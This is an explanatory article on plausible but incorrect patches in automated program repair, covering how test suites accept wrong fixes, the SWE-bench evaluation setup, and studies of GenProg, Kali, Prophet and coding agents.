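# Plausible but incorrect patches in automated program repair

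## What is a plausible but incorrect patch?

Automated program repair is software that writes patches, which are changes to a program's source code meant to remove bugs. Repair tools and the researchers who evaluate them mostly judge a patch by running the patched program on a set of test inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Researchers call a patch plausible but incorrect when it passes every one of those tests but is still wrong. The problem is older than language models. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how patches are judged, from the early repair tools to today's coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (a project's files and their history), edits it and runs commands in a loop until it submits a patch.

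### Tests and the repair loop

A test is code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A test of a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The check is usually an assertion, a line that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold. A test suite is a collection of tests, which developers rerun after a change to check whether they broke anything. Each test also needs a way to determine whether the result is correct, which researchers call the test oracle. Most often the oracle is the expected value that a developer wrote into the assertion, but Wu and colleagues also count a reference program, whose output testers assume is correct, and a person who judges the result.

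The classic design for a repair tool is generate-and-validate. The tool starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails, exposing the bug, and others pass, checking behavior that already works. In *Bugs.jar*, a collection of Java bugs for repair research, a suite of this kind serves as the correctness specification. The tool first locates suspect code, for instance by recording which lines the failing tests execute and the passing tests do not. It then proposes edits there, such as deleting a statement, tightening a condition or copying in a line from elsewhere in the program. It runs the suite on each edited version and keeps those that pass. If none pass, it proposes more edits until its time runs out. The tool's only evidence about the program's behavior is the test results, so a fault that no test exposes has no effect on which patch it keeps.

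Coding agents work from a written description of the bug and often start without a test for it, so many write one. Agentless, a language-model repair system that Wu and colleagues discuss, generates tests that reproduce the reported bug and uses them to choose among its candidate patches.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A patch is plausible if it passes every test in a given test suite. It is correct if it gives the intended behavior on all valid inputs and breaks nothing that worked before. A plausible but incorrect patch is called an overfitting patch, a term from statistics, where a model overfits when it matches the data it was fitted to but does badly on new data. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) trace the problem to incomplete tests, since a patch can pass the tests that guided its generation and fail held-out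 tests, which were not used to produce or select it.

The same definitions can be written as sets. Given a fixed set of candidate patches and a finite test suite T, let A(T) be the plausible patches, which pass every test in T, and let C be the correct patches, which satisfy the full requirement. The overfitting patches are those in A(T) but not in C. If every expected output in T is right, a correct patch passes every test, so C lies inside A(T). The two sets would be equal only by chance, because T covers a finite number of inputs and the requirement usually covers far more.

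Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the test suite checks only that 2 and 5 give 5 and that 1 and 9 give 9. A patch that always returns the second number passes both tests. Adding a third test, in which 7 and 3 should give 7, rules this patch out because it returns 3. In general, if a suite T′ contains all of T and some further tests, every patch in A(T′) is also in A(T), because a patch that passes every test in T′ also passes every test in T.

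According to Wu and colleagues, that rule holds only if the candidates stay the same and each test gives the same result every time it runs. If a tool repeats its search with the larger suite, it may generate different patches, or spend so much time running tests that it misses a correct fix it would otherwise have found. The newly excluded patches also may not be faulty, since the added tests may have the wrong expected outputs.

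C is hard to observe because the full requirement is seldom written down. Researchers usually rely instead on the reference patch, the fix written by the project's own developers, which papers also call the gold, golden, oracle or ground-truth patch. Under the customary rule, as Ye and colleagues describe it, a generated patch is correct if it is identical to the reference patch or if analysts judge the two semantically equivalent, meaning that they behave the same. Requiring identical text alone would be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their code from the developers' version, some by changing a different place in the program. Requiring equivalent behavior can also be too strict, because a reference patch may include incidental choices that are not part of the requirement.

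### An example from SymPy

SymPy is an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its `Point2D` class represents a point in the plane, and the code that creates a point rejects imaginary coordinates. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but users can turn this evaluation off. In the case known as sympy-22714, a user turned it off and tried to create the point (1, 2). SymPy stopped with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real.

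The error came from this check:

```python
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

Here `im(a)` stands for the imaginary part of a coordinate. Python conditions treat zero as false and most other values as true. With evaluation on, the imaginary part of 1 is zero, so the check raises no error. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) explain in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that with evaluation off, `im()` returns a value that counts as true whatever the input. Every numeric coordinate therefore triggers the error.

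A coding agent called CodeStory wrapped the whole check in another condition, `if evaluate:`, so the check no longer runs when evaluation is off and the false error disappears. SymPy's developers kept the check running in all cases and fixed its condition by replacing `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`. Their version raises the error only when SymPy can establish that the imaginary part is not zero.

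Both patches fix the reported crash, and both passed the tests the benchmark ran. They behave differently when given the point (i, 1) with evaluation off, where i is the imaginary unit.

| Point requested, evaluation off | Buggy program | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error (wrong) | creates the point | creates the point |
| (i, 1) | error | creates the point (wrong) | error |

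An input on which a patched program behaves wrongly is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that a patch is incorrect. Failing to find one does not show that the patch is correct. Wang and colleagues found their counterexample with a differential test, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and reports any difference. Comparing the text of the two patches was not enough for them to understand the bug; they also had to read how SymPy defines `im()` and `is_zero`. They class the agent's patch as a regression because it accepts the invalid point, which even the buggy program rejected.

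### How SWE-bench judges a patch

The SymPy case is a task in SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". Developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then discarded those that would not install or run, or whose test results did not change with the fix, which left 2,294 tasks.

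Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "tests" in the path form the test patch, and all other changes form the reference patch. The researchers ran the test files with only the test patch applied, then again with the reference patch added. A fail-to-pass test fails on the first run and passes on the second, so it detects the problem that the developers fixed. A pass-to-pass test passes on both runs and checks that existing behavior still works. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has one, along with 51 pass-to-pass tests.

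The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but it does not see the tests. Once it submits a patch, the evaluation software restores the old repository, applies the test patch and the agent's patch, and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the software cannot apply. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing rule in the current official service, which gives no credit for a partial fix.

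This check is strict but narrow. The test command runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, and the pass-to-pass tests come from those same files. These files suit the developers' change, but an agent may solve the problem by editing other code, and Wang and colleagues point out that the tests may not cover everything the agent's patch affects.

Three other collections of tasks recur in this research:

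- SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and drew the subset from those that survived.
- Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, gathered 1,865 larger tasks from 41 repositories, 18 of them private, and supplied written requirements with each. OpenAI at first recommended it as a successor to Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.
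- Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014), in *Defects4J*, released 357 real bugs from five Java programs. *Defects4J* now holds 854 active bugs from 17 projects, each with a developers' fix stripped of unrelated changes and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

Tools that repair Defects4J bugs usually receive the test suite and search for patches that pass it, whereas agents on SWE-bench work without the tests used to evaluate their patches. Wang and colleagues therefore associate "overfitting" with the older Defects4J setting and use "plausible but incorrect patches" for agents. Wu and colleagues use "overfitting" in both settings, so in their usage the two terms are synonyms.

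### False acceptance and false rejection

A test suite can pass an incorrect patch (a false acceptance), as happened with sympy-22714, or fail a correct one (a false rejection).

OpenAI gives an example of unfair rejection from the original SWE-bench, in a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that one function ignores its `copy` parameter and asked whether they were missing something. Making the parameter work would be a reasonable fix, but the developers decided to retire it. Their test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, in the exact wording they chose in a discussion the agent cannot see. A patch that makes `copy` work therefore fails, as does one that words the warning differently.

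A false acceptance is a patch in A(T) but not in C, and a false rejection is the reverse. Adding tests can only shrink A(T), so it can remove false acceptances but not false rejections. Fixing a false rejection requires correcting or deleting the offending test.

The literature has no settled names for these errors. Some papers call a false acceptance a false positive because they count a passing patch as a positive. Ye and colleagues look for overfitting patches, so their false positive is a correct patch wrongly flagged as overfitting, which is a false rejection. Deng and colleagues call the rejection of a valid solution a false negative. A reader has to check each paper's definition before comparing error rates.

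### Overfitting and contamination

A separate fault is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or their solutions in training. SWE-bench draws on public repositories that many companies use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company probed could reproduce the reference patch, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Given a task number and a fragment of an issue in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the developers had added to the login code. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

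A patch recalled from training may be correct, since it is the developers' own, but the score is misleading because the answer was in the training data. An overfitting patch is itself faulty, and the task may not have been in the training data at all. Wu and colleagues separate the two problems because either can occur without the other. A new task can have weak tests, and a task with thorough tests can have its solution in the training data. Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination by using private code, along with public code under licenses that discourage its use in commercial training, but these measures do not strengthen weak tests.

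Contamination can also hide a test suite's rejection of correct patches. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled the parameter from later Django versions. A model that did not recall it could write a correct fix and still fail the tests.

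## How was it found that most early automatic repairs were wrong?

In 2015 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reran the patches that three repair tools had produced for C programs and checked what the patched programs did. The tools' developers had reported fixing about half of the bugs they tried with two of the tools, and all of them with the third. The group found correct patches for only two or three bugs per tool.

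### The reported repairs

The best known of the three tools, GenProg, uses genetic programming, a search method modeled on natural selection. It starts with a population of random edits, each deleting a statement or copying one in from elsewhere in the program. It scores each edited program by the tests it passes, then recombines and mutates edits from the programs that score well. GenProg's developers reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs at $8 each. The bugs came from open-source C programs such as the PHP and Python interpreters and the image library libtiff.

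Two later tools made the same kinds of edits as GenProg but searched for them differently. AE, which two of GenProg's developers helped to write, works without randomness and tries to skip edits equivalent to ones it has already tried. It reportedly fixed 54 of the same 105 bugs. RSRepair, also published under the name TrpAutoRepair, came from a different group and makes random single edits without evolving them. It was tested on 24 of the bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed, and reportedly fixed all 24.

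In these figures, a bug counted as fixed once the tool accepted a patch for it. Several papers had analyzed the patches, but the MIT group could find none that systematically checked whether they were correct. In one study, people answered questions about code that GenProg had patched, and the researchers concluded that the patches were as maintainable as human ones and took less effort. The study gave no indication of whether any participant noticed that the patches were wrong. The one discrepancy came when another team tried GenProg on Java programs and GenProg produced patches for only 16 of 119 bugs, or 13%, compared with the 52% reported for C.

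### Rerunning the released patches

GenProg's developers had released their patches, test suites and evaluation software, and the patches from AE and RSRepair were also available. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded this material, applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared the output with the correct output. They checked all 414 GenProg patches (the tool had often produced several for one bug), all 54 AE patches, and 120 RSRepair patches, the first five for each bug.

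All three are generate-and-validate tools, so all of these patches should have been plausible. But only 110 of the GenProg patches, 44 of the RSRepair patches and 27 of the AE patches gave correct output on all the test inputs. GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 bugs, but for 37 of them, no patch gave correct output on all the test inputs.

Qi and colleagues traced the problem to what they call weak proxies, which are acceptance checks that are easier to satisfy than a check for correct output. Here the proxy was the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. Zero conventionally means success, but a program can write a corrupted image file and still exit with zero. Of the 78 scripts that ran libtiff's tests, 73 checked only the exit code. As a result, 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches were accepted even though they gave wrong output on the test inputs.

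The fault in the PHP tests was more complicated. PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's test harness, the software that launches the tests and collects the results, ran that script with the PHP interpreter it had just patched. A patch could therefore change the behavior of the script that was testing it. The harness also discarded the part of the result that records a crash. Besides patches that passed all the tests, it accepted patches that crashed the test script or made it exit with code zero after a test had failed. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues show an extreme example, an accepted PHP patch whose main function does nothing except exit with code zero. GenProg's results included 196 patches for 28 PHP bugs, but only 29 of those patches, for five bugs, were plausible.

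RSRepair used the same testing software, and only 5 of its 75 libtiff patches were plausible. Similarly, only 5 of AE's 17 libtiff patches and 7 of its 22 PHP patches were plausible.

### Judging the plausible patches

Qi and colleagues then examined each plausible patch to see whether it fixed the bug. They judged 5 of GenProg's 414 patches correct, 4 of RSRepair's 120, and 3 of AE's 54. Some of the correct patches fixed the same bug as another, so GenProg and RSRepair had each fixed two bugs and AE had fixed three.

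Qi and colleagues had a test that exposes the fault in every incorrect patch. Many of these tests were already in the suites and only needed a script that checked the output. For the plausible but incorrect patches, they wrote new tests. They also confirmed that the developers' version of each program gives the right output on the new inputs, and that every patch they had judged correct behaves the same as the developers' version. Other researchers can therefore check that a patch is incorrect by running the test. Qi and colleagues concede that it can be hard, or even meaningless, to say whether a patch is correct, but they argue that the intended behavior was clear for all of these bugs.

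The table sorts the reported fixes by the best patch each tool had for each bug.

| Best patch for the bug | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output on the existing test inputs | 37 | 14 | 27 |
| Plausible but incorrect | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Reported as fixed** | **55** | **24** | **54** |

The 37 GenProg failures on existing inputs came from the test scripts. Subtracting the plausible cases from the reported ones gives 23 in PHP and 14 in libtiff. The PHP failures were clearly harness errors, because the developers' tests would have rejected those patches if the harness had run them properly and read the results. The libtiff failures are harder to classify because, as Qi and colleagues understood it, libtiff's own developers wrote the scripts that check only the exit code. If so, the patches passed the project's tests as they stood and could be called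 plausible. Qi and colleagues call them implausible because they produce wrong output on the test inputs.

In the 16 plausible but incorrect cases, the tests had no input that would have exposed the fault. Only these cases are overfitting in the usual sense. The PHP harness needed better scripts rather than more tests, but better scripts would not have caught these 16 cases. Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction in their review of this episode, and recommend that evaluators keep the result and log of each test so that a skipped test or a misread result cannot be counted as a success.

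Other bugs gave similar results. Qi and colleagues also looked at 11 bugs from the first GenProg papers and found incorrect patches for nine; the other two were in small demonstration programs of under 30 lines. Qi and colleagues cite a similar result for Java from *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), in which Durieux, Martinez and colleagues examined 42 plausible patches by hand and judged only 8 undoubtedly correct.

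### Repairs that delete functionality

Qi and colleagues read the patches and found that most, including some that looked complicated, had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit` so that the code after it never runs. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27.

The usual explanation was that only one test exercised the feature containing the bug. Removing the faulty code stopped that test from failing and did not make any other test fail. Developers can work with such a test suite because they know what the feature is for and do not want to remove it, but the repair tools had only the tests to guide them.

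One libtiff patch shows how much damage this can do. The library checks for integer overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. The programmers had coded the check incorrectly, so it sometimes raised false alarms. One test triggered a false alarm, but none contained an input that the check should reject. GenProg and AE both produced patches that removed the check, and the patched library passed the tests. Removing the check also reopened a known security hole from an earlier version of libtiff, CVE-2006-2025, which could let a remote attacker run their own code. The coding agent's patch for SymPy, described earlier, made a similar trade.

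Other patches broke standard decompression in the compression program gzip, or introduced memory leaks by deleting the code that frees memory. Some deletions were less harmful. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained an unfamiliar setting, and the patches removed the code that prevented it from starting. Qi and colleagues accept that such a change may help a program keep running, even though it is not a correct repair.

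They built a tool called Kali to see how well deletion alone could repair programs. Kali ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug and takes the top 500. It then tries three kinds of edit: forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserting a `return` before a statement, and removing a statement. It tests these edits in a fixed order and accepts a patch that gives correct output on every test input. For the bugs it patched, Kali had at most 1,700 candidates to try, while the other tools seem to have had tens of thousands. It also searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed a developer to name the file to edit.

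Kali and AE each produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three. GenProg produced plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for two. Kali can produce correct patches only because the right fix is sometimes to delete code. For example, the developers fixed one Python bug by simply removing an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues note that GenProg's correct patches also only deleted code.

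The comparison of plausible patches is a little unfair to the older tools, because Kali ran with corrected test scripts, while the others had searched with faulty ones and could stop at a patch that a correct script would have rejected. Even so, Kali found correct fixes for at least as many bugs as tools that can copy in code, although it cannot write new logic. The results therefore gave no evidence that the more elaborate searches were worth their added complexity on these bugs. Qi and colleagues suggested using Kali's patches to help developers find the faulty code, rather than to fix bugs, since Kali often changed the same line or function as the developers' own fix.

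### GenProg with better tests

Poor tests might have explained GenProg's incorrect patches, so Qi and colleagues checked whether it would find correct ones with good tests. They repaired the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts check the output, and added a test for each fault they had found in GenProg's plausible patches. Then they reran GenProg on every bug for which it had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

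The first round gave 13 new patches for two bugs, one in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but incorrect. Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to expose them, and when they ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

Better tests had removed the wrong patches without leading GenProg to any new correct ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's edits may not be able to express a correct fix for these bugs, or that its search may be too inefficient to find one. Measurements of which fixes GenProg can express support the first explanation. They conclude that stronger test suites do not help GenProg, which is true if the aim is more correct repairs. But a developer who would otherwise have merged the libtiff patch is clearly better off with no patch. However, Qi and colleagues wrote their new tests after seeing exactly how each patch went wrong, and a developer using GenProg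 would not have had that information.

### A controlled experiment on student programs

The MIT group had analysed existing patches. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) set out to measure overfitting directly, using one set of tests to guide repairs and another to judge them. The team included Claire Le Goues, who had led the 2012 GenProg study. They needed many buggy programs with two thorough and independent test suites, which large projects rarely have, and found them in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis.

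The course had six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting syllables. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and after each submission they learned how many tests their program had passed, but not what the tests were. Smith and colleagues obtained 998 different buggy programs from these submissions, along with each student's final version.

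The instructor had written one test suite for each assignment from its requirements, choosing an input for each kind of case. Smith and colleagues call these the black-box tests, because writing them does not require looking at the code. They made a second suite, the white-box tests, mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyzes a program to generate inputs that reach its different branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand for any branches it missed. Each suite had 6 to 10 tests.

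In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues used GenProg and RSRepair to try to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one black-box test and passed at least one. They gave the tools only black-box tests, in four amounts ranging from a quarter of the suite to all of it. They ran each tool 20 times per program with each amount, which made 62,240 attempts per tool. When a patch passed all the tests the tool had been given, they ran it on the white-box suite. They also tried AE in a smaller side experiment.

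| Tool | Buggy programs patched | Held-out tests passed, median patch | Held-out tests passed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| RSRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

A typical GenProg or RSRepair patch therefore passed every test used to build it and failed a quarter of the held-out tests. These percentages do not measure what share of the patches were wrong, because a patch that passes 75% of the held-out tests still overfits, provided the expected outputs are right.

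Some patches made the program worse. RSRepair tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed when the program had already passed most of its tests. GenProg tended to do so when the program had passed fewer than about 75% of its tests, and above that level it gained very little.

Both tools produced patches that passed more of the held-out tests when guided by more of the instructor's suite. The trend was statistically significant, though Smith and colleagues caution that none of their trends explained much of the variation between patches. This is compatible with the MIT result, in which better tests left GenProg with no new patches, because Smith and colleagues measured the share of held-out tests passed, which can rise while a patch stays wrong. The tools were also repairing programs of a few dozen lines, which is easier than repairing an interpreter like PHP.

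Smith and colleagues then swapped the suites, guiding the tools with the white-box tests and judging the patches with the instructor's. The patches did much worse, and the researchers concluded that tests written from requirements guide repair better than generated ones. But the swap also changed the tests used for judging, so part of the gap could be because the instructor's tests were harder to pass.

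One of the median programs shows what the generated tests lacked. The student's function worked except when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. In that case it reached the end without returning anything. One of GenProg's patches removed part of an earlier condition and added this:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The patched function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless an earlier condition has returned. Only one of the six white-box tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The patch passes all six tests but fails two of the instructor's tests that the student's original program had passed.

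| Input | Correct median | Student's program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 | no value returned | 1 |
| (6, 2, 8) | 6 | 6 | 8 (wrong) |
| (8, 6, 2) | 6 | 6 | 2 (wrong) |

With a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that kept all the student's conditions and returned the third number only when they ruled out the first two. That patch gives the right median for any three numbers. Both patches pass the same six tests, so GenProg could not use the test results to select the right one.

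Smith and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing overfitting. GenProg normally strips unnecessary edits from a patch once it has found one, and some researchers had expected smaller patches to overfit less, but Smith and colleagues found no difference between the stripped and unstripped versions. They also combined several patches for the same program and chose each output by vote. This gave a very small improvement for RSRepair patches built on the generated tests, and none in the other cases.

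Finally, Smith and colleagues compared the tools with the students by running each student's final program on the white-box tests. The students had overfitted too, as many of their programs did well on the instructor's tests but failed some of the white-box tests. The median student fix did slightly better than the median patch from either tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the students' results varied much more. They conclude that the tools did no worse than novices. Novices are a modest standard, and the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the tools and the students were equally good. The students also had the advantage of being able to read the assignment.

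### The response from GenProg's developers

GenProg's developers accepted much of the criticism of their benchmark. Qi and colleagues had reported that the developers knew about the script errors and were working on them. The crash fault in the PHP harness was already gone, but the harness still ran tests with the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes. In *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues (2015) expanded the original 105 bugs to 185, checked each one more rigorously, and released the student programs as IntroClass.

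On the benchmarks' website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, the maintainers write that some of the test suites are "inadequate for making strong claims about correctness" and single out libtiff's as particularly weak. They thank Qi and colleagues and direct users to the corrected test software that the MIT group released. They also defend their original decision to rely on tests written by each project's developers, explaining that they lacked the knowledge to work out what every program was meant to do. They describe the MIT group's additional checks as reflecting that group's own intuitions about the desired behavior. In 2017 four of the benchmarks' creators published a short note on these issues, with results from other versions of the test software.

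Le Goues also worked with Motwani, Soto and colleagues on a later reassessment using larger programs. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* tested four repair techniques, including GenProg and RSRepair, on bugs from real Java projects. Depending on the technique, 10.6% to 19.0% of the bugs received patches, and 13.8% to 46.1% of those patches passed an independent set of tests.

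## Why does searching for a patch that passes the tests find wrong ones?

Test suites don't check every behavior of a program, and wrong patches that pass them are usually much more common than correct ones. A tool that tries enough candidates is therefore likely to find one of these wrong patches before a correct one. How often this happens depends on the quality of both the candidates and the tests.

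### Gaps in the tests

The simplest gap in a test suite is code that no test runs, which a patch can break without changing any test result. Code run only by the failing test is almost as vulnerable, because a patch can delete it to stop the failure, as many of Kali's patches did. Coverage tools, which record which lines the tests run, make this kind of gap fairly easy to find.

Tests do not help rule out a wrong patch when they run the code but have no assertion that checks the result. Wu and colleagues point out that coverage shows only whether a test reached a line, while the assertions determine whether a wrong output makes the test fail. In an extreme case, the libtiff scripts ran the image-processing code but checked only the exit code, not the images.

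A test can also run the code and check the result, but never with the kind of input that would expose the fault. This happened in django-10973, a SWE-bench task that changes how the web framework Django passes a password to the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database. The new code puts the password in an environment variable and starts the client with Python's `subprocess.run`, which accepts only strings as the values of environment variables. Django's developers therefore converted the password to a string, but some agents did not. In simplified form, the two versions are:

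```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # developers
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # agent
```

The benchmark's tests try only string passwords such as "secret", for which both lines do the same thing. If the password is a number, the agent's version fails. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 agent patches with this fault that had passed the tests. One came from the agent then at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

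The existing test already runs the faulty line and checks the value it sets, so catching the fault required a new kind of input, not more coverage or a stricter assertion. The verdict holds only if a number is a valid password setting. Yu and colleagues don't mention a number in their summary of the request, but the developers would have had little reason to add the conversion if every password were already a string.

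### Wrong patches outnumber correct ones

Suppose a function returns yes or no for each of ten possible inputs, and the tests check six of them. There are 16 possible combinations of outputs for the other four inputs. All 16 pass the tests, but only one is correct. Real programs have far more inputs, and their outputs can take more than two values. But repair tools do not try every possible behavior, so whether wrong patches outnumber correct ones in practice depends on which edits a tool can make.

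Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured this for two of their own tools, SPR and Prophet. Both tools make the same kinds of edit to C programs, such as tightening an `if` condition, adding a condition around a statement, or replacing one variable with another, but they try the edits in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet starts with the edits that a statistical model, trained on patches by human programmers, scores as most likely to be correct.

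Long and Rinard used the benchmark on which GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. They judged 36 of the 105 to be deliberate changes in functionality rather than bugs, which left 69 bugs in eight programs. For each bug they built 16 search spaces, each the set of all patches a tool could try. They varied how many suspect statements the tool could edit (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and which of two extensions it could use, if any. One extension allowed more complex conditions, and the other allowed more complex replacement expressions. The standard version of each tool edits 200 statements and uses neither extension.

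The search spaces contained no correct patch for 45 of the 69 bugs. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24, for 12 hours per search space, and recorded every plausible patch. They say correctness was easy to judge for these bugs because the correct patches were small and matched the developers' patches. No bug had more than four correct patches in any search space, and most had one or none.

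Plausible patches were far more common than correct ones. The table gives the totals for the standard version of Prophet and lists PHP separately because its test suite is much larger.

| | PHP | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the suite | 8,471 | 12 to 773 |
| Plausible patches found in 12 hours | 285 | 2,564 |
| Correct patches among them | 18 | 7 |

One in 16 plausible patches was correct for PHP, compared with only about one in 366 for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's stronger tests. For three PHP bugs, the tests ruled out every wrong patch that the tools tried, but most of the plausible PHP patches overall were still wrong. The explanation is reasonable, though the comparison isn't controlled, because PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests.

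The way the tools build conditions helps to explain these numbers. In their standard versions, the tools compare a variable with a constant taken from the variable's values during the failing tests. A condition can pass if it happens to separate the failing runs from the passing ones, even if the variable has nothing to do with the bug. When Long and Rinard also allowed "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables, Prophet's plausible patches for the programs other than PHP rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six.

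### Why a larger search space can give fewer correct fixes

A tool cannot find a correct patch that its edits cannot express, which was one suspected reason for GenProg's poor results. Giving a tool more edits can put more correct patches in its search space. The table shows what happened to Prophet on the 24 bugs when Long and Rinard enlarged its search space from the standard one to the largest.

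| | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| First plausible patch was correct | 15 | 6 |
| First plausible patch was wrong | 7 | 11 |
| No plausible patch in 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but the first patch Prophet found was correct for nine fewer bugs. For SPR, that number fell from 11 to 7.

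Long and Rinard give two reasons. The larger space had more than ten times as many candidates, and testing them used up the 12-hour limit. For seven bugs, Prophet found no plausible patch in that time, although the space contained a correct one. The larger space also had more wrong patches that passed, and these blocked the correct patch when Prophet reached them first. This happened for 4 bugs in the standard space and 11 in the largest. Weak tests also add to the testing time, because a tool can drop a patch as soon as one test fails but has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes.

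SPR and Prophet searched the same standard space of patches with the same tests, but in different orders. Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 bugs and SPR's for 11. Every plausible patch passes the tests, so Prophet's advantage came from ordering candidates with a model of what human patches look like. Long and Rinard conclude that repair tools need information beyond the test suite to fix any but the simplest bugs.

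Their ratios apply to two tools that work through a list of small edits. A language model writes a patch after reading the code and, usually, a description of the bug, so a much larger share of its attempts may be correct. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against applying the ratios to other systems. They note, however, that sampling many patches from a language model also raises the chance of finding a valid fix and the chance of finding a wrong patch that passes the tests.

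### How many passing patches are wrong?

The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on two quantities. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, and let b be the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept. Assume for now that every correct patch passes. Out of all attempts, a share p are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)b are wrong and pass. The wrong share among passing patches is therefore:

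**(1 − p)b / (p + (1 − p)b)**

The table shows this calculation per 1,000 attempts for tests that accept one in five wrong patches (b = 0.2). The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| p | Correct patches | Wrong patches that pass | Wrong share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 190 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 80 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 40 | 5% |

In all three rows, the tests reject 80% of wrong patches, but when nearly all attempts are wrong, the 20% that pass still far outnumber the correct ones. Studies of early repair tools and of strong coding agents could therefore report very different shares of wrong patches among passing patches, even with equally strict tests. The share rises if the tests also reject some correct patches. At p = 0.05, it goes from 79% to 88% if half of the correct patches fail.

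A better model raises p, so a larger share of its passing patches should be correct even with the same tests. The gain may be smaller than the table suggests, because b can rise too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied systems that generate several answers and use an imperfect check to choose one. On three sets of programming problems, the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models. One plausible reason is that a stronger model's wrong answers are more often nearly right. If b rose from 0.2 to 0.5 as p rose to 0.6, the wrong share would be 25% instead of 12%. That is still well below 79%, and with p at 0.6 the wrong share could never exceed 40%, the share of all attempts that are wrong.

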